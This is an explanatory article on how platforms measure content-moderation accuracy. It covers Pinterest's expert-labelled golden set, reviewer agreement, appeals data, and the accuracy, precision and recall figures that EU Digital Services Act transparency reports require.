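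Expert time is scarce, so Pinterest directs it to content unlike anything already in the set. One program converts each image into numbers that describe what it shows, and a second uses them to estimate how likely the image is to belong to the existing set. Images with low estimates go to the experts first. To track progress, Pinterest divides images into 256 broad visual groups and reports the share of groups that the set covers. However, a group counts as covered if the set contains a single image from it, even though a rule about art may allow one nude photograph and prohibit another that looks similar.

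Pinterest deliberately includes a larger share of rare and difficult content in its golden set than users normally see, so a reviewer's score on the set does not measure how often that reviewer is wrong in daily work. It separately measures how much the set's mix of content differs from the live platform's.

The set also helps Pinterest monitor a language model that estimates how much content breaks its rules. This model replaced majority labels from three people, which made the work more than 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster. Pinterest tests the model on the newest items to check whether it handles new kinds of content. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. Because the content and prompt are unchanged, a significantly different score suggests a technical fault or randomness in the model's output.

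### Consistency and correctness

Pinterest uses kappa to measure consistency (whether reviewers agree with one another), and measures correctness by comparing their decisions with the experts' labels. Tian and colleagues use both measures together to diagnose problems.

| Consistency | Correctness | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Unclear policy or poor training | Review both |
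| High | Low | Reviewers share a misunderstanding | Retrain everyone on that part of the policy |

If all the forum's moderators flag "He called me an idiot" and the experts call it harmless, the moderators need retraining on posts that recount insults. Hiring more moderators and training them the same way would repeat the mistake.

The diagnosis for low consistency is less certain, because kappa can also be low when harmful content is rare in the sample, a few reviewers are careless, or cases are borderline. Comparing kappa on the same items before and after a change avoids the first problem.

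High consistency with low correctness can also mean that the experts are wrong. Pinterest treats the experts' labels as the truth by design, so if the reviewers understood the policy and the experts did not, it would still count the reviewers' labels as errors. Pinterest ranks its policy writers above the experts, so before retraining anyone, it could send the writers some of the disputed items with all the labels hidden.

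Pinterest's reviewers appear to share many mistakes, judging by the company's own figures. On a golden set of adult content, using the majority decision of three reviewers instead of a single reviewer's decision raised precision by 2.5 percentage points and recall by 4.0 points, and lowered the false positive rate by 2.8 points. Tian and colleagues publish only differences from a single reviewer, but their figures for nine alternatives are consistent with each other only if a single reviewer has a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 14%.

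If three reviewers each catch a harmful item with probability *r* and make their mistakes independently, the majority catches it with probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³. The same formula works for false positives.

| | One reviewer | Majority of three, measured | Majority of three, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | about 75% | about 79% | about 84% |
| False positive rate | about 14% | about 11% | about 5% |

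Tripling the number of reviewers therefore brought less than half the expected gain in recall and about a third of the expected fall in false positives. The reviewers may have misunderstood the policy in the same way, or some images may be hard for everyone, which is likely in a set chosen to include difficult cases. Pinterest could find out by asking reviewers to explain their decisions on the items that all three got wrong.

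The three-person majority was more accurate than any language model on this test. The majority was 3.6 points more accurate than a single reviewer, while GPT-5, the most accurate model, was 0.9 points more accurate. GPT-5 caught more harmful content than the majority did but had a much higher false positive rate. Pinterest's live systems combine several methods, so they may do better than any single model.

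### Quality checks on everyday decisions

Moderation teams also check a sample of their daily decisions. According to TSPA, a colleague or a dedicated quality team usually reviews the sampled decisions again. In what TSPA calls reverse quality sampling, a team can also send cases with known answers through the normal queue to test a particular rule or an unusual case. This works only if reviewers cannot tell the test cases from real ones. Test cases are hard to disguise when the decision depends on a user's history or when the danger in an old post has passed.

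TSPA adds two kinds of error to false positives and false negatives. In a "wrong selection", the reviewer acts on harmful content but takes the wrong action or cites the wrong policy. In a technical error, the decision is right given what the reviewer could see, but something else makes the outcome wrong. In the case of the Argentine poem, for example, the moderator saw only one of its eight images. Retraining the moderator would not have helped, but showing them the whole post might have prevented the removal.

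When errors increase, TSPA recommends looking for the root cause in five steps: define the problem, gather data, list possible causes, confirm one, and fix it. The team then checks whether the fix worked. Suppose wrongful removals of reported insults double in a week. If the rise is limited to one office, reviewers there may have missed a training update. If it begins everywhere on the same day, a change to the classifier is a more likely cause. Restoring the comments helps the affected users, but the errors will continue until the team fixes the cause.

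### Appeals as a source of cases

Appeals are a source of possible errors that takes little extra work to use, because somebody has to review them anyway. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to platforms since the EU's Digital Services Act, a law regulating online services, began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million.

A reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company may reverse a decision because the user has supplied new information. The auditor should therefore record what the first reviewer could see and whether the second reviewer saw anything more.

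Appeals are also a biased sample. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints from EU users about action it had taken and only 5,782 about its refusal to act. An auditor relying on these complaints would see very few false negatives. YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of the reversals concerned restrictions on payments to creators, who have money at stake and an easy way to complain, so the rate is weak evidence of how well YouTube handles hate speech.

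Even for one kind of decision, the reversal rate depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wronged users appeal and 0.5% of the others do, the platform receives 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. It will reverse 53% of the appealed decisions, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. If only 1% of the wronged users appeal, the reversal rate falls to 18%, although the number of wrongful removals is the same.

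In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy makes the same objection to calculating precision from appeals. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that wrongful actions increased at least somewhat, but the share of all actions that were wrong cannot be calculated from appeals.

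Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, much as an error auditor does. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could review the content. For posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, it disagreed in 70% of 1,433 cases.

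In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. An auditor should leave these cases out because nobody at the Centre saw the disputed content. Counting them as platform errors would raise the share from 59% to 88%.

The Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, while Meta estimates that more than 90% of all its Facebook removals are correct. Both figures could be right, as the example of the 10,000 posts shows. Overturned decisions are useful for finding patterns and choosing training examples, but a platform needs a random sample of decisions to measure its error rate. It should also keep appealed cases separate from that sample, or the test set will gradually fill with disputed cases.

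### The EU's duty to report accuracy

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia object in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the law does not specify which score to use, which content to test, or whose labels count as correct. A platform could choose the score, content and labels that make its system look best.

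Wei and colleagues show how misleading literal accuracy can be, using a filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. On about 1.7 million news comments, the filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue for using precision and recall instead, and link these measures to the EU's rights to free expression and non-discrimination.

Neither score solves the problem of reference labels. Annotators could apply the law, but somebody would first have to turn legal definitions into guidelines that people without legal training can use. They could more easily apply the platform's own rules, which already exist in that form. The choice of content also matters, because recall on all visible content may differ greatly from recall on posts that users have reported.

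Before there was a common format, platforms published different kinds of figures. According to PPC Land, Meta gave an "automation overturn rate" of 7.47%, which leaves out every mistake that nobody reversed. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since settled which scores platforms must report. Platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, and explain how they calculated them. The largest platforms must also break the scores down by official EU language. But the instructions for these scores still do not specify who should assign the reference labels or how to choose the test content. They also require recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense if read literally,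 because recall depends on the harmful posts that the system missed, and those were not automatically removed.

### What the first common reports contain

The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compare those of eight social media platforms. If a platform calculated its three scores on one test set, they also reveal what share *s* of that set broke the rules:

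*s* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong, and the denominator is the number of errors (misses and false positives) per item that broke the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
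| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

These shares are rough guides, because a platform may have averaged the scores of several systems. They still suggest that the platforms tested very different content. YouTube's figures imply that a program that removed nothing would have been as accurate as its real system. YouTube's recall may be so low because its software sends much of the content it detects to human reviewers, and those cases might not count as automatic removals. TikTok's test set seems to have contained hardly any harmless posts, so its scores are weak evidence of how its system treats ordinary videos. Snapchat's three scores cannot come from one test set, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 0.89.

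TikTok's accuracy appears to have fallen from 99.2% to 91.8% in six months. Its moderation may have become worse, but a new definition or a different test set could also explain the drop. Meta's figures also depend on what it counts. Its worldwide precision for all removals on Instagram was just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, but the EU report gives 97% for automated moderation.

Several platforms did not follow the instructions on languages. Facebook and Instagram reported scores for all 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Scores for Finland, for example, could hide poor performance in Swedish, which only a minority of people there speak.

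The reports would be much easier to compare if platforms published the confusion matrix for each test set, along with the guidelines and sampling method. Outsiders would still have to relabel some of the content to find mistakes that a platform's reviewers and classifier share. The Act lets approved researchers request platform data, but Davy expects it to take time before anyone knows what they can learn from it.
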